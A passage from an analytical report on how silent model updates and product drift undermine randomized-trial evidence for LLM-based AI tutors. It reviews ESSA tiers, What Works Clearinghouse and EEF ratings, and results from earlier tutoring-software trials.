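# What evidence to require before deploying AI tutors that are often updated

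## How AI tutors change, and why a trial assumes they do not

An AI tutor is software that teaches a pupil individually. Researchers have built such programs since the 1980s, and for most of that time the software chose the next exercise and displayed hints that people had written in advance. Many newer tutors hold a conversation instead. The pupil types a question or a wrong answer, and a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from a vast amount of text, writes the reply. Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, one of the first such tutors for schools, in 2023. Later examples include Medly, which coaches English teenagers for science exams, and study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

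A school district or ministry considering an AI tutor wants to know whether pupils will learn more with it. The usual way to find out is a randomized trial, which assigns pupils, classes or schools by chance to the product or a comparison and tests everyone at the end. Planning, running and publishing a trial commonly takes a year or more. This delay matters little for a textbook, because schools buy the same book that pupils used in the trial. But a tutor built on a language model may change from month to month, often without schools being told.

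### The parts of a tutor

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, all at Khan Academy, 2026) describes what happens when a pupil stuck on a multiplication exercise asks Khanmigo for help. A filter screens the message for unsafe content. The message then goes to a component called the Math Agent, which can check the pupil's working with a small program for exact algebra and flag mistakes, because language models make mathematical errors of their own. The main language model receives the result, along with the exercise, its correct answer, the conversation so far and a set of standing written instructions called the system prompt. These instructions set the tutor's manner, for instance that it should guide the pupil without giving the final answer. The model then writes the reply.

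Other tutors combine their parts differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode consists of written instructions added to the company's ordinary models. OpenAI chose this approach because it could revise the instructions quickly, and it accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes in return. Pupils can also switch the mode off mid-conversation. In the British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message the model drafted. Without that tutor, the platform would be a different product, even with the same model and instructions.

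A tutor's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour on a given date, and a version is one dated configuration. How a school uses the tutor is not part of the configuration, but any trial measures the combined effect of both.

| Part | Who can change it | How often | Would the school know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier, or the developer by choosing another | New releases every month or two; smaller adjustments at any time | Rarely, and the developer may not know either |
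| Written instructions | The developer | Any day | Only if the developer announces it |
| Problem-checking tools | The developer | Any day | Only if the developer announces it |
| Exercises, and the pupil's record that goes to the model | The developer; teachers, where they can choose or adjust exercises | Weekly to yearly | In part |
| Safety filters | The developer and the supplier | Any day | Seldom, unless pupils complain of blocked messages |
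| Interface | The developer | Every few months | Yes, once pupils open it |
| The school's use | Teachers and school leaders | Every lesson | Yes, though the developer and the evaluator may not |

### Changes by the supplier, the developer and the school

Tutoring companies commonly rent a model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and request it by name. Some names are aliases, which the supplier points to its newest model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five successive models behind the alias chat-latest between 5 May and 7 October 2026, each the latest in ChatGPT at the time. Study mode runs inside ChatGPT, so its instructions could have stayed the same while the model changed every few weeks.

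Other names include a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and refer to one fixed model. A developer that wants a stable tutor can keep using one of these (version pinning), but the supplier can still change the systems around the model. In February 2026 OpenAI made two models about 40 percent faster without changing the models, and in September it fixed a fault in how two newly released models processed images, which would matter to any tutor that looks at photos of handwritten work. Speed may matter too. When Udeshi and colleagues shortened the Math Agent's output, full replies arrived a third sooner and conversations ran about 5 percent longer, though the shorter output may have had other effects.

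Outsiders can detect some of these adjustments. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter x every hour for more than four months to 189 model addresses at ten suppliers, and compared the probabilities returned for the next piece of text. They found 37 likely changes. Most of the suppliers where they found changes had between 0.8 and 2.2 per address per year. The method can detect a single step of further training, so many of the 37 changes may have been too small for a pupil to notice.

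Larger shifts also seem to occur while a model's name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 the same start-up investment decisions in September 2025 and a year later, and found a significantly different pattern of bias. These decisions did not involve tutoring, but Khanmigo has also run on GPT-4.1. The cause of the most dramatic change is unclear. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a strong effect that a dated GPT-4o model had produced in May 2026 fell to exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. A hidden change by the supplier would explain that, but so would a fault in the experimental set-up, even though the researchers checked their procedure and the model's name.

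Suppliers also withdraw models. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, in the middle of the school year. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for these. Teachers who had built their own tutor inside ChatGPT had the same problem earlier in the year, when education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots only until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A contract is unlikely to help. Facchini read the terms of five suppliers and one hosting platform and found that none guarantees a stable model or an announcement of changes.

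*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. Of the nine suppliers it scored, eight keep public release notes, but only four document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated model is behind it. Schools need a broader definition that covers any configuration change nobody tells them about, because head teachers are unlikely to see a notice on a page for software developers.

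Developers probably change tutors more often than suppliers change models. Khan Academy ran over 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months, most of them for a week or two, and adopted the changes that improved its measures. Some changes had large effects. Moving the main reply from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 cut the rate at which the tutor gave away final answers by about 97 percent. Trimming the Math Agent's guidance cut that rate by about 85 percent, but it also lowered cognitive engagement, a measure of how actively pupils reason in the conversation, by 18 percent. Udeshi and colleagues usually assign conversations, not pupils, to the variants, so on some days there is no single current version, and one pupil may use the old tutor in the morning and the new one in the afternoon.

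Schools can use a tutor in different ways even when the software stays the same. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the teachers who ran the trial of Medly's tutor. Only six of 39 replied, so the results are only indicative. Two had set the tutor as homework and four had used it in lessons. Two of the six had not attended Medly's training.

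### What a randomized trial measures

Suppose a district has 800 pupils in a remedial mathematics programme. A computer randomly assigns 400 to use the tutor and 400, the comparison group, to carry on with their usual practice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured, such as motivation and help at home. In May all 800 sit the same test, marked out of 100. The tutor group averages 53 and the comparison group 50. Scores within each group have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15 marks. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the SD, which is 3 / 15 = 0.2 SD.

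Drawing lots again would have produced slightly different groups and a slightly different gap. The 95 percent confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 marks (0.06 to 0.34 SD) for groups of this size. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100.

Now suppose that 100 of the 400 pupils never opened the tutor and averaged 44, while the 300 who did averaged 56. A fair comparison with the other group, which averaged 50, includes all 400. Evaluators call this analysis by assigned group, or intention to treat. Counting only the 300 users would give an effect of 0.4, but pupils who log in differ from pupils who don't, and the comparison group includes pupils who would never have logged in, whom nobody can identify. Including all 400 estimates the average effect of providing the tutor when some pupils ignore it, which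 is what a district wants to know.

Harrison and colleagues analysed Medly in this way after four weeks. After adjustment for an earlier test, pupils with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others averaged 11.39, an effect size of 0.33 (interval 0.18 to 0.48). However, three in ten pupils missed the final test, including 33 percent of the comparison group and 28 percent of the tutor group, and random assignment does not protect against that kind of loss.

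### One estimate, several versions

This procedure remains valid even if the tutor changes during the trial. If it changes in January, the two groups remain comparable, and the gap between them in May is still the effect of giving one group the tutor, changes included. But applying the result to the tutor on sale assumes that the treatment has no hidden versions, which is one part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

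Write T(v) for the effect size that a trial would find if its pupils used version v, and only version v, from start to finish. A real trial runs across versions 1 to k. Let w(v) be the share of all the pupils' hours with the tutor that fell under version v, so that the shares add up to 1. Then, apart from sampling error,

trial estimate ≈ w(1)·T(1) + w(2)·T(2) + … + w(k)·T(k).

The buyer needs to know T(n), where n is the version on sale next term, and n is usually not one of versions 1 to k.

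The formula follows from a simple model of learning. If each hour with version v adds a fixed amount g(v) to the final score, and pupils spend H hours with the tutor, then T(v) = H·g(v). If a pupil divides the H hours among several versions, each version adds its g(v) times the hours spent on it, and the total gain is the weighted average above.

Suppose pupils in a trial spend 60 percent of their hours on a version of the tutor with an effect of 0.05, 30 percent on one with an effect of 0.10, and the last 10 percent on one with an effect of 0.25. The trial estimate would be about 0.085. If next term's tutor resembles the last version, its effect will be about three times that estimate. If the supplier has replaced the model with one that hands out answers, the effect may be zero or negative. The confidence interval does not account for either possibility, because a larger trial narrows it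 around 0.085, not around the effect of the version for sale.

A buyer also cannot assume that a newer version is better. Udeshi and colleagues found that newer models do not improve on every dimension that matters for tutoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, is relevant to tutors that mark written answers. It found that the severity of marks shifted in all five updates it examined. Agreement scores rose when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5 and fell by more when it went from 4.5 to 4.6.

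The average is only approximate because the simple model leaves out several effects. Learning builds on earlier learning and fades, so an hour in September and an hour in April do not count equally towards a test in May, and a version that worked well for pupils with months of practice might do less for beginners. The version also affects how many hours pupils spend on it. One that opens by itself attracts more use than one behind a button, so its share w(v) depends partly on its design. Results also vary with the time of year. Khan Academy's main measures rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because only the more motivated pupils were still practising, and a version released in December would appear to have caused the rise.

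Pupils adapt as well. After a change that stopped Khanmigo from giving away answers, some of them soon found new ways to get answers out of it, and part of the gain disappeared. T(v) can therefore fall while v stays the same. T(v) is also measured against a comparison group that has its own software. Some of the pupils without Medly were revising with other digital platforms, which change too.

### Evaluation lag and intervention drift

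Harrison and colleagues distinguish two problems. Evaluation lag is the time between a technology becoming available and credible evidence about it appearing. Intervention drift is the change in the product, or in its use, during that time. An old trial of a textbook that hasn't changed since involved lag but no drift. A tutor that changes twice during a four-week trial has drifted even if the results come out the following month. Faster publication shortens the lag and leaves less time for drift after the trial, but it doesn't address changes made during the trial.

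Evidence from a trial may still be useful after the tutor changes. Harrison and colleagues point out that models and interfaces may change quickly while functions such as adaptive practice and diagnostic feedback stay much the same, and the teaching purpose behind them may last even longer. In their view, a trial can inform a decision about a later version to the extent that the two versions share those functions. How far the trial's results apply to the later version can only be an informed guess until somebody tests that version.

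Trials usually run long enough to make some drift almost certain. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, examines 741 registered research projects involving AI, in education and other fields. Their average planned length is 11.3 months, long enough to span more than three generations of the leading laboratories' models. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), from the American education nonprofit Bellwether, adds that fast-changing models make rigorous trials harder to plan.

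Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, reported in *One Click Away*. It covered two school years, longer than the average. The table shows the trial's dates alongside releases from OpenAI, whose models Khanmigo has used. A release date shows when Khan Academy could have switched models, but not whether or when it did.

| Date | The trial | OpenAI's models |
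|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | First school year begins | New dated version of GPT-4o (20 November) |
| Spring 2025 | First year continues | GPT-4.1 (14 April) |
| Summer 2025 | Break between the two years | GPT-5 (7 August) |
| Autumn 2025 | Second year begins | GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| 29 January 2026 | Khan Academy makes the tutor open by default | |
| Spring 2026 | Last part of the second year | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April) |
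| July 2026 | Teaching is over | GPT-5.6 (9 July) |
| August 2026 | The paper appears | |
| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September) |
| 14 January 2027 | | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down |

Until 29 January 2026, in the middle of the trial's second year, pupils had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to reach the tutor. After that, it opened shortly after the page loaded. The second-year result therefore averages over two interfaces, even if nothing else about Khanmigo changed. After teaching in the trial ended, Khan Academy gave its district partners a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice. A district that read the paper in August 2026 and bought Khanmigo for the autumn would have received an interface that none of the trial's pupils had used.

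## What evidence frameworks ask for and how they treat updates

A district without time to read trial reports can look for a rating instead. In the United States, the main rating is an evidence tier under the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a 2015 school funding law. England has a separate system for rating trials, and several private bodies certify products. These ratings are all based on a finished study or a finished design, so a buyer of an AI tutor needs to know whether the rating specifies the version studied, whether it expires, and whether it lapses when the product changes.

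### The four ESSA tiers

Under the Act, a product or practice counts as evidence-based if at least one well-designed and well-implemented study has found a statistically significant improvement in pupils' results or another relevant outcome. An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large, which usually means that the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. The study's design determines the tier. A randomized trial or other experiment gives Tier 1 (strong evidence). A quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without assigning them at random, gives Tier 2 (moderate evidence). A correlational study gives Tier 3 (promising evidence) if it controls for differences between users and non-users, such as earlier marks. A product with no such study can still reach Tier 4 if research gives good reason to expect it to help and there are "ongoing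 efforts to examine the effects".

The Act sets no minimum number of pupils. The often quoted figure of 350 comes from regulations that officials apply when choosing among applicants for competitive grants. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) describes these stricter criteria and offers them to districts as an optional guide. The criteria refer to the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education studies.

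| Tier | Study | Result | Sample | Match with the pupils to be served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | Experiment that meets Clearinghouse standards without reservations | A significant positive effect and no overriding significant negative one | At least 350 people, at more than one site | Both population and setting overlap |
| 2, moderate | Experiment or quasi-experiment that meets the standards, with or without reservations | As for Tier 1 | As for Tier 1 | Population or setting overlaps |
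| 3, promising | Experiment, quasi-experiment or correlational study with statistical controls | A significant positive effect | No minimum | No rule |
| 4, demonstrates a rationale | None of the product itself; a logic model informed by research | None | None | No rule |

A logic model describes how a product's main features should lead to the intended gains. Several smaller studies can together reach the 350, and a Clearinghouse report that combines studies can take the place of a single study.

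The criteria set no minimum effect, so the effect a trial needs depends heavily on its size. If a developer individually assigns 350 pupils to two equal groups and does not adjust for earlier scores, the standard error of the effect size is about 2/√350, or 0.11, and the effect must reach about 0.21 SD to be significant. With 20,000 pupils, 0.03 SD is enough, and either trial could earn Tier 1.

Federal money depends on the tiers to varying degrees. According to Education Week (2016), the Act's school improvement programmes accept only the top three tiers, while other programmes require evidence of some kind or merely encourage it. The Department decides how much weight the tiers carry in each grant competition. Conditions can also apply to the supplier instead of the product. The Act, as quoted in Results for America's *Scan of the Evidence Provisions in the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA)*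 (2016), says that schools running a schoolwide programme with Title I money, meant for schools with many poor pupils, may hire outside providers "with expertise in using evidence-based or other effective strategies". A district that pays for a tutor from local funds does not have to meet any federal tier, but some large districts ask for evidence anyway. *The Most Popular Ed-Tech Products Don't Meet Research Standards* (Langreo, 2023) reports that Los Angeles and Chicago had begun to require it from vendors.

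Neither the Act's definition nor the Department's guidance contains a rule about product versions. A tier has no expiry date, and nobody has to reconsider it after an update. The version numbers in the grant criteria refer to editions of the Clearinghouse's handbook, and a rating counts if reviewers made it under edition 2.1, 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. Under the criteria, evidence from another population or setting may count at a lower tier. Officials could write a similar discount for evidence from an older version of a product, but the guidance has none. The Act's definition calls for continuing study only at Tier 4, the weakest.

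### An invented tutor and its tier

Suppose a developer sells a mathematics tutor called Fennel to middle schools. A pupil who makes a mistake gets a hint and must finish the problem alone. Fennel qualifies for Tier 4 because the developer has written a logic model, can cite research on hints and practice, and is planning a trial.

The trial randomly assigns half of its 600 pupils, who come from 12 schools in two districts, to use Fennel. Nearly all the pupils take an independent test at the end of the year, and the effect size is 0.20 (interval 0.04 to 0.36). The result is significant and the sample is large enough, so Fennel moves to Tier 1 for districts with similar pupils and schools. A district that wants Fennel for 17-year-olds can claim only Tier 3 from the same trial, because neither its pupils nor its setting overlaps with those in the trial.

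The following year, the supplier withdraws the language model, and the developer switches to its successor but keeps the written instructions the same. No rule requires a review, so Fennel remains in Tier 1 on paper. Whether it still belongs there depends on whether Fennel with another model is the same "intervention", which the Act's definition doesn't settle. A district might reasonably accept the old trial if the new hints closely resemble the old ones, but someone would have to compare them.

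Pupils who get stuck complain, so the developer then changes Fennel to show a complete worked solution whenever a pupil asks for one. A sceptical official could use the grant criteria to argue that the trial no longer supports Tier 1 for the product on sale. The criteria attach evidence to a "key project component" and define a logic model as a list of such components, the presumed active ingredients. The trial tested hints that left the pupil to finish the problem, and Fennel no longer relies on them. Fennel could return to Tier 4 only if the developer rewrote the logic model and found research suggesting that solutions on request help pupils learn.

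| Stage | If Fennel remains the same intervention | If each change makes a new intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |
| After the positive trial | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| New language model | Tier 1 | Tier 4, with the old trial as part of the rationale |
| Worked solutions on request | Tier 1 | Tier 4 with a new rationale, otherwise none |

A buyer will probably see the middle column on the developer's website, because the guidance doesn't make anyone responsible for withdrawing a tier.

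Even a disappointing new trial might not change the product's tier. Suppose the developer tests the latest Fennel on another 600 pupils and finds an effect of 0.02. The Act requires "at least one" positive study, which the developer still has from the first trial. Under the grant criteria, a negative finding counts against a product only if it is statistically significant and appears in the same study or in a Clearinghouse report on that product. The Department does advise buyers to ask what most of the studies found. But a developer with one good trial doesn't reach a higher tier by paying for another, and may have to explain a worse result.

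### The What Works Clearinghouse

The Clearinghouse dates from 2002, when the No Child Left Behind Act required schools to use "scientifically based research" and officials had to decide what that meant. Its current rules are in Version 5.0 of its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022). Trained reviewers first check whether a study is eligible. It must be publicly available in English, use an accepted design, and come from the 20 years before the review. Most of its participants must be in the United States or in one of five other mainly English-speaking countries, including the United Kingdom. There is no minimum duration, so the Medly trial's four-week length wouldn't make it ineligible.

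Reviewers then ask whether anything other than the product could explain the result. The outcome test must be reliable and must not favour one group, as a test built from the tutor's own exercises would. In subjects with plenty of independent tests, a test written by the developer no longer counts towards a single study's rating. A randomized trial that keeps most of its pupils can receive the top rating, Meets WWC Standards Without Reservations. A quasi-experiment, or a randomized trial that loses too many pupils, can receive at most Meets WWC Standards With Reservations. All other studies receive Does Not Meet WWC Standards.

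One of these rules requires the groups being compared to be studied over the same or overlapping periods. This excludes a comparison that developers will find tempting after an update. Suppose Fennel's developer compares the scores of this year's pupils, who used the new version, with those of last year's pupils, who used the old one. The Clearinghouse would reject the study because a reviewer could not separate the effect of the software from that of other differences between the years, such as a new teacher or test.

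Reviewers of a single study used to treat a bundle, such as software supplied with another programme, as a confound. Under Version 5.0 of the handbook, they accept that a trial can validly estimate the effect of the whole package. By the same reasoning, a trial that ran across three versions of a tutor could meet the standards, even though its estimate would be a weighted average of the three versions' effects.

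Neither the eligibility rules nor the descriptions of the ratings mention software versions or an expiry date. The closest they come to a version is the years in which pupils used the product, which reviewers compare, along with details such as the product's name, the place and the grade, when they check whether two papers report on the same pupils. The 20-year limit is long for software, since a trial published in 2026 stays eligible for review until 2046. Teams working on a particular topic may set a shorter limit where the context has changed substantially, and the handbook gives 15 years as an example. The limit only determines which studies enter a review, so it doesn't cancel a rating that reviewers have already given.

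The Clearinghouse can also combine all the studies of one product into an intervention report, which averages their effects and adjusts for sample size and similar differences. Fennel's two trials are equally large, so the average of 0.20 and 0.02 is 0.11. Each trial has a standard error of about 0.082, which gives the average a standard error of 0.082/√2, or 0.058. The interval runs from just below zero to 0.22, so the combined effect is not significant, and reviewers would rate Fennel's effects as uncertain. This is harsher than the single-study route to a tier, which kept Fennel in Tier 1, and it is probably more accurate for the product on sale. But the average hides the finding that the version with hints worked and the version with solutions did not. Reviewers would have to treat the two versions as separate products to show that.

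### Padlocks and certificates

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds independent trials in schools, gives each trial a security rating of zero to five padlocks. The rating starts from the weakest of three features: the design, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect, and the share of pupils lost before the final test. A randomized trial that can detect 0.2 SD and loses no more than 10 percent of pupils starts at five. Each further 10 percentage points of lost pupils lowers the highest possible rating by one padlock. Reviewers may then remove more padlocks for other weaknesses, such as comparison schools gaining access to the programme. On this scale, the Medly trial, which lost three in ten pupils, would get at most two or three padlocks.

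Padlocks measure how far to trust a result, whatever the result was. A trial that finds no benefit can hold all five, and the Foundation reports the effect separately as months of additional progress. That makes a padlock rating harder to misuse as an endorsement than an ESSA tier, which a product gets only when something positive has turned up. On updates the Foundation's criteria offer no more help. None of them concerns the product's version or the age of the trial, so the rating has nothing that could lapse. It belongs to one trial, and the buyer must work out whether the tutor in that trial is the one for sale. (England's government also publishes safety standards for generative AI products, but those concern a tutor's behaviour, not whether pupils learn more.)

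Private certificates often rest on less evidence. Digital Promise, an American nonprofit, awards one to developers who show that research on learning shaped the design of their product, and it doesn't require a trial. Such a certificate may well stay meaningful when the language model changes, but a buyer would learn little from it about Fennel after the switch to worked solutions. Buyers should ask any certifier for the certificate's date, the configuration examined and the terms of renewal, because sellers don't always volunteer them. Kahoot! (2026), which sells a classroom quiz tool, advertises a Tier 3 rating along with gold certificates for efficacy, ethics and equity from a body called EduEvidence. The advertisement gives no version, study date or expiry date for any of them.

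Raters may also disagree about the same product. Pedro (2026), in *One of the biggest challenges for evidence-informed education*, recalls a comparison of ten American clearinghouses that found they did not use the same studies or reach the same conclusions. He attributes this partly to differences in how strict their standards are.

### How many products hold a tier

Most popular classroom software lacks published research that meets any ESSA tier. Among the 100 products that American schools used most, LearnPlatform (2023), a company that tracks the use of educational software, found 26 with such research. Only nine of these had a study at Tier 3 or above, and the other 17 rested on a rationale (Tier 4). Instructure's *The EdTech Evidence Report*, which includes the same analysis, also reports that 39 percent of the products had published research of some kind and 17 percent held Digital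 Promise's research-based certificate.

Instructure, which owns LearnPlatform, repeated the exercise with the nonprofit InnovateEDU for 150 tools in use between August and December 2025, this time separating products built for education from general consumer technology. Instructure (2026) reports that 40 percent of the purpose-built tools met one of the four tiers, with 2 percent in Tier 1, 5 percent in Tier 2, 14 percent in Tier 3 and 19 percent in Tier 4. Only 2 percent of the consumer tools met any tier. About a fifth of the purpose-built tools were in Tiers 1 to 3, meaning they had a positive study behind them. GovTech's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* applies that fifth to all 150 tools, which overstates how many have such a study.

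The two counts suggest progress, but they are not directly comparable because the later percentages leave out the consumer tools. Instructure also has a stake in the results, since it sells evidence services to software companies and its own Canvas platform is in Tier 3. For the 2026 count, its staff recorded the highest tier that outside reviewers had verified for each tool, so one good study was enough, however many updates had followed. Nobody has published a count of products whose current version earned its tier. For tutors built on language models, that count would surely be much lower.

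Erin Mote, who heads InnovateEDU, told a Senate subcommittee that Tier 4 should be the minimum for any tool in an American classroom, calling it "the non-negotiable ticket" to enter (Mote, 2026). That minimum would exclude most consumer tools in their current form, but it would do less to separate good tutors from bad ones, because a developer can reach Tier 4 with a plausible account of how its tutor should work. Other proposals raise the requirement in stages as a product becomes more widely used. Most districts currently ask for less. In CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of school technology leaders, 56 percent of districts required vendors to provide safety information, and fewer required information on whether a product's design was based on evidence.

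### The Clearinghouse after the cuts

The Institute of Education Sciences, the federal office that runs the Clearinghouse, also funded many of the trials the Clearinghouse reviews. Early in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cut 90 percent of the Institute's staff and $900 million of its contracts (Education Week, 2026). *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes* (Bassok, Jackson and Kurlaender, 2026) reports that nearly all data collection, evaluation and research stopped at once, and that Congress roughly maintained the Institute's funding in the budget it passed in February 2026. There is therefore money to rebuild, but many of the people who ran the work have left.

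The Department had hired Amber Northern, of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, to plan what should come next. Her proposal, which the Institute of Education Sciences (2026) released on 27 February, would narrow the Clearinghouse to practice guides and related tools, and end its ad hoc reviews of individual studies and products. Practice guides recommend ways of teaching, such as methods for building early reading skills, and users told Northern that they were the most useful thing the Clearinghouse made. Her reasons for the change include a shrinking audience and reviews that take up to three years. She also notes that researchers have little incentive to repeat one another's studies, so evidence on any one product builds up slowly. A three-year review is a problem for AI tutors. One that ended when the proposal was released would have begun in early 2023, when Khanmigo was just being launched.

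The Department has not committed to the plan. In Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026), the acting director, Matthew Soldner, speaks of the need to put "elements of" it into operation. Cara Jackson, a researcher from one of its working groups, warns in the same article that more speed could mean less rigour and more misleading claims by vendors. In December 2026 Pedro described the Clearinghouse as considerably scaled down. Version 5.0 of the handbook is still the current edition on the Clearinghouse's website.

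If the Department adopts the plan, federal reviewers will not rate individual tutors. Private reviewers, or officials judging grant applications, will assign the tier for a new trial of an AI tutor. Practice guides would matter more, because under the grant criteria a recommendation with a strong evidence base can itself qualify as Tier 1 evidence. A developer could claim that tier for the teaching method inside its tutor without testing the tutor. The claim would still hold after any number of model changes because it concerns only the method, even though a new model can change how well the tutor carries out that method.

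Northern also wants the Clearinghouse to open its database to other software, so that purchasing platforms can show a product's evidence rating before a district buys it. The existing ratings would then reach many more buyers. But unless each record also includes the study dates and the configuration pupils used, a district will see the result of an old trial next to whichever version of the tutor is currently on sale.

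## What trials of earlier tutoring software established

Researchers ran large randomized trials of several tutoring products that did not use language models. On independent tests, most effects were between zero and 0.2 SD. The same product could make no difference one year and a clear difference the next, so a change in results is weak evidence that the software itself got better or worse.

### Written rules, written hints and practice until mastery

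Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, from the American company Carnegie Learning, is among the best studied of these products. Its designers broke algebra into many small skills, such as subtracting a number from both sides of an equation, and wrote rules for correct steps and common mistakes. If a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 enters 3x = 25, the step matches a rule for adding 5 instead of subtracting it, and the software displays the message written for that mistake. A pupil who is stuck can ask for a hint and then for more specific ones, also written in advance.

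Tutors of this kind also estimate which skills a pupil has mastered. The usual calculation, Bayesian knowledge tracing, starts with a probability p that the pupil knows the skill. It allows for a pupil who knows the skill but slips (probability s) and for one who doesn't know it but guesses correctly (probability g). After a correct answer the probability becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g],

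and after a wrong answer it becomes

p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The software then adds (1 − p′)t, where t is the chance of learning the skill from one attempt. With p = 0.4, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.15, one correct answer raises the probability to 0.79, and a second raises it to just over 0.95, a common threshold for mastery. If a pupil gets the first question wrong, the probability drops to 0.22, and the pupil then needs three correct answers in a row to pass the threshold.

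In Cognitive Tutor, each section of the course covers several skills, and a pupil who masters them all moves on to the next section. According to *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018), the software also moves on any pupil who runs out of problems, and a teacher can move pupils to another section at any time. ASSISTments, a free homework platform run by Worcester Polytechnic Institute, is simpler. It presents textbook problems with immediate feedback and hints on request, along with sets of problems that pupils practise until they master a skill.

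Products like these suited trials because pupils who made the same mistake months apart saw the same message, unless an author had rewritten it for a new release. Evaluators could therefore describe what pupils had received by naming the product and its version. A language model can word its reply differently each time, even when nobody has changed anything.

### Results of the large trials

In the No Child Left Behind Act, Congress called for a rigorous study of educational technology. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reported the first year's results. The study covered 16 commercial products in 132 schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned volunteer teachers, more than 400 in all, to use a product or to teach without it. They tested about 9,500 pupils in the autumn and spring of the 2004–05 school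 year, using tests independent of the developers.

By spring, first graders averaged 50.2 in reading in classrooms with the software and 49.5 in those without it, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (SD). The difference was 0.02 SD in fourth-grade reading and 0.07 SD in sixth-grade mathematics, while algebra pupils with software scored slightly lower than those without. None of these differences was statistically significant, although about nine in ten of the teachers said they would use the product again.

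A 2009 report with the same main title, by Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, added a second year and gave separate results for ten products. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading product, had a significant effect, of about 0.09 SD. Even if none of the ten products worked, there would be about a 22 percent chance of at least one significant positive result. The percentage of questions answered correctly was 1.3 points lower for pupils with Cognitive Tutor than for pupils without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

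A larger trial of Cognitive Tutor began in 2007. The research organisation RAND matched 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states and randomly assigned them to the full Carnegie Learning course or their usual algebra course. Pupils on the Carnegie Learning course typically spent two days a week on the software and three on classroom lessons. Morones (2013), a journalist at Education Week, reported that the trial cost $6 million and that RAND gave schools no special support so that the results would reflect ordinary use. Each school took part for two years, with new pupils in the second.

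*The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2017) reports a high-school effect of −0.10 SD in the first year (interval −0.3 to 0.1) and 0.22 SD in the second (0.02 to 0.42). The middle-school estimates were similar, at −0.03 and 0.19, but with fewer pupils neither was significant. Steve Ritter, Carnegie Learning's chief scientist, equated the second-year result with a doubling of what pupils learn in a year of high school mathematics. The simple average of the two high-school years is 0.06 SD.

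ASSISTments had a more consistent result, though from a smaller trial. *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* (Sales, Prihar and colleagues) describes a trial in which the research institute SRI International randomly assigned 45 middle schools to use it or not. The schools were in Maine, where the state gave every pupil a laptop. At the end of the second year, seventh graders in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on TerraNova, a commercial standardized test (interval 0.06 to 0.30). The research organisation WestEd then repeated the trial in 63 North Carolina schools, but the pandemic closed them in spring 2020, before the state tests. Feng, Huang and Collins (2023) followed the pupils into eighth grade and found signs of a lasting benefit, which they report in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*.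 These signs are encouraging, but they don't replace the missing state test results.

Two recent trials tested products without a conversational tutor. Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, tested Maths-Whizz, an adaptive mathematics tutor, with 10,369 pupils in 63 English primary schools. Each school used it in some year groups and not in others. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports an effect of 0.08 SD for all pupils and 0.14 SD for those eligible for free school meals. Pane, Doss and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, randomly assigned 64 Texas schools to use Zearn, an online mathematics programme, or to continue as before. After two years, the estimated effect was roughly 0.1 SD, enough to move an average pupil to the 53rd or 54th percentile, but it was not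 statistically significant.

### Why the test matters so much

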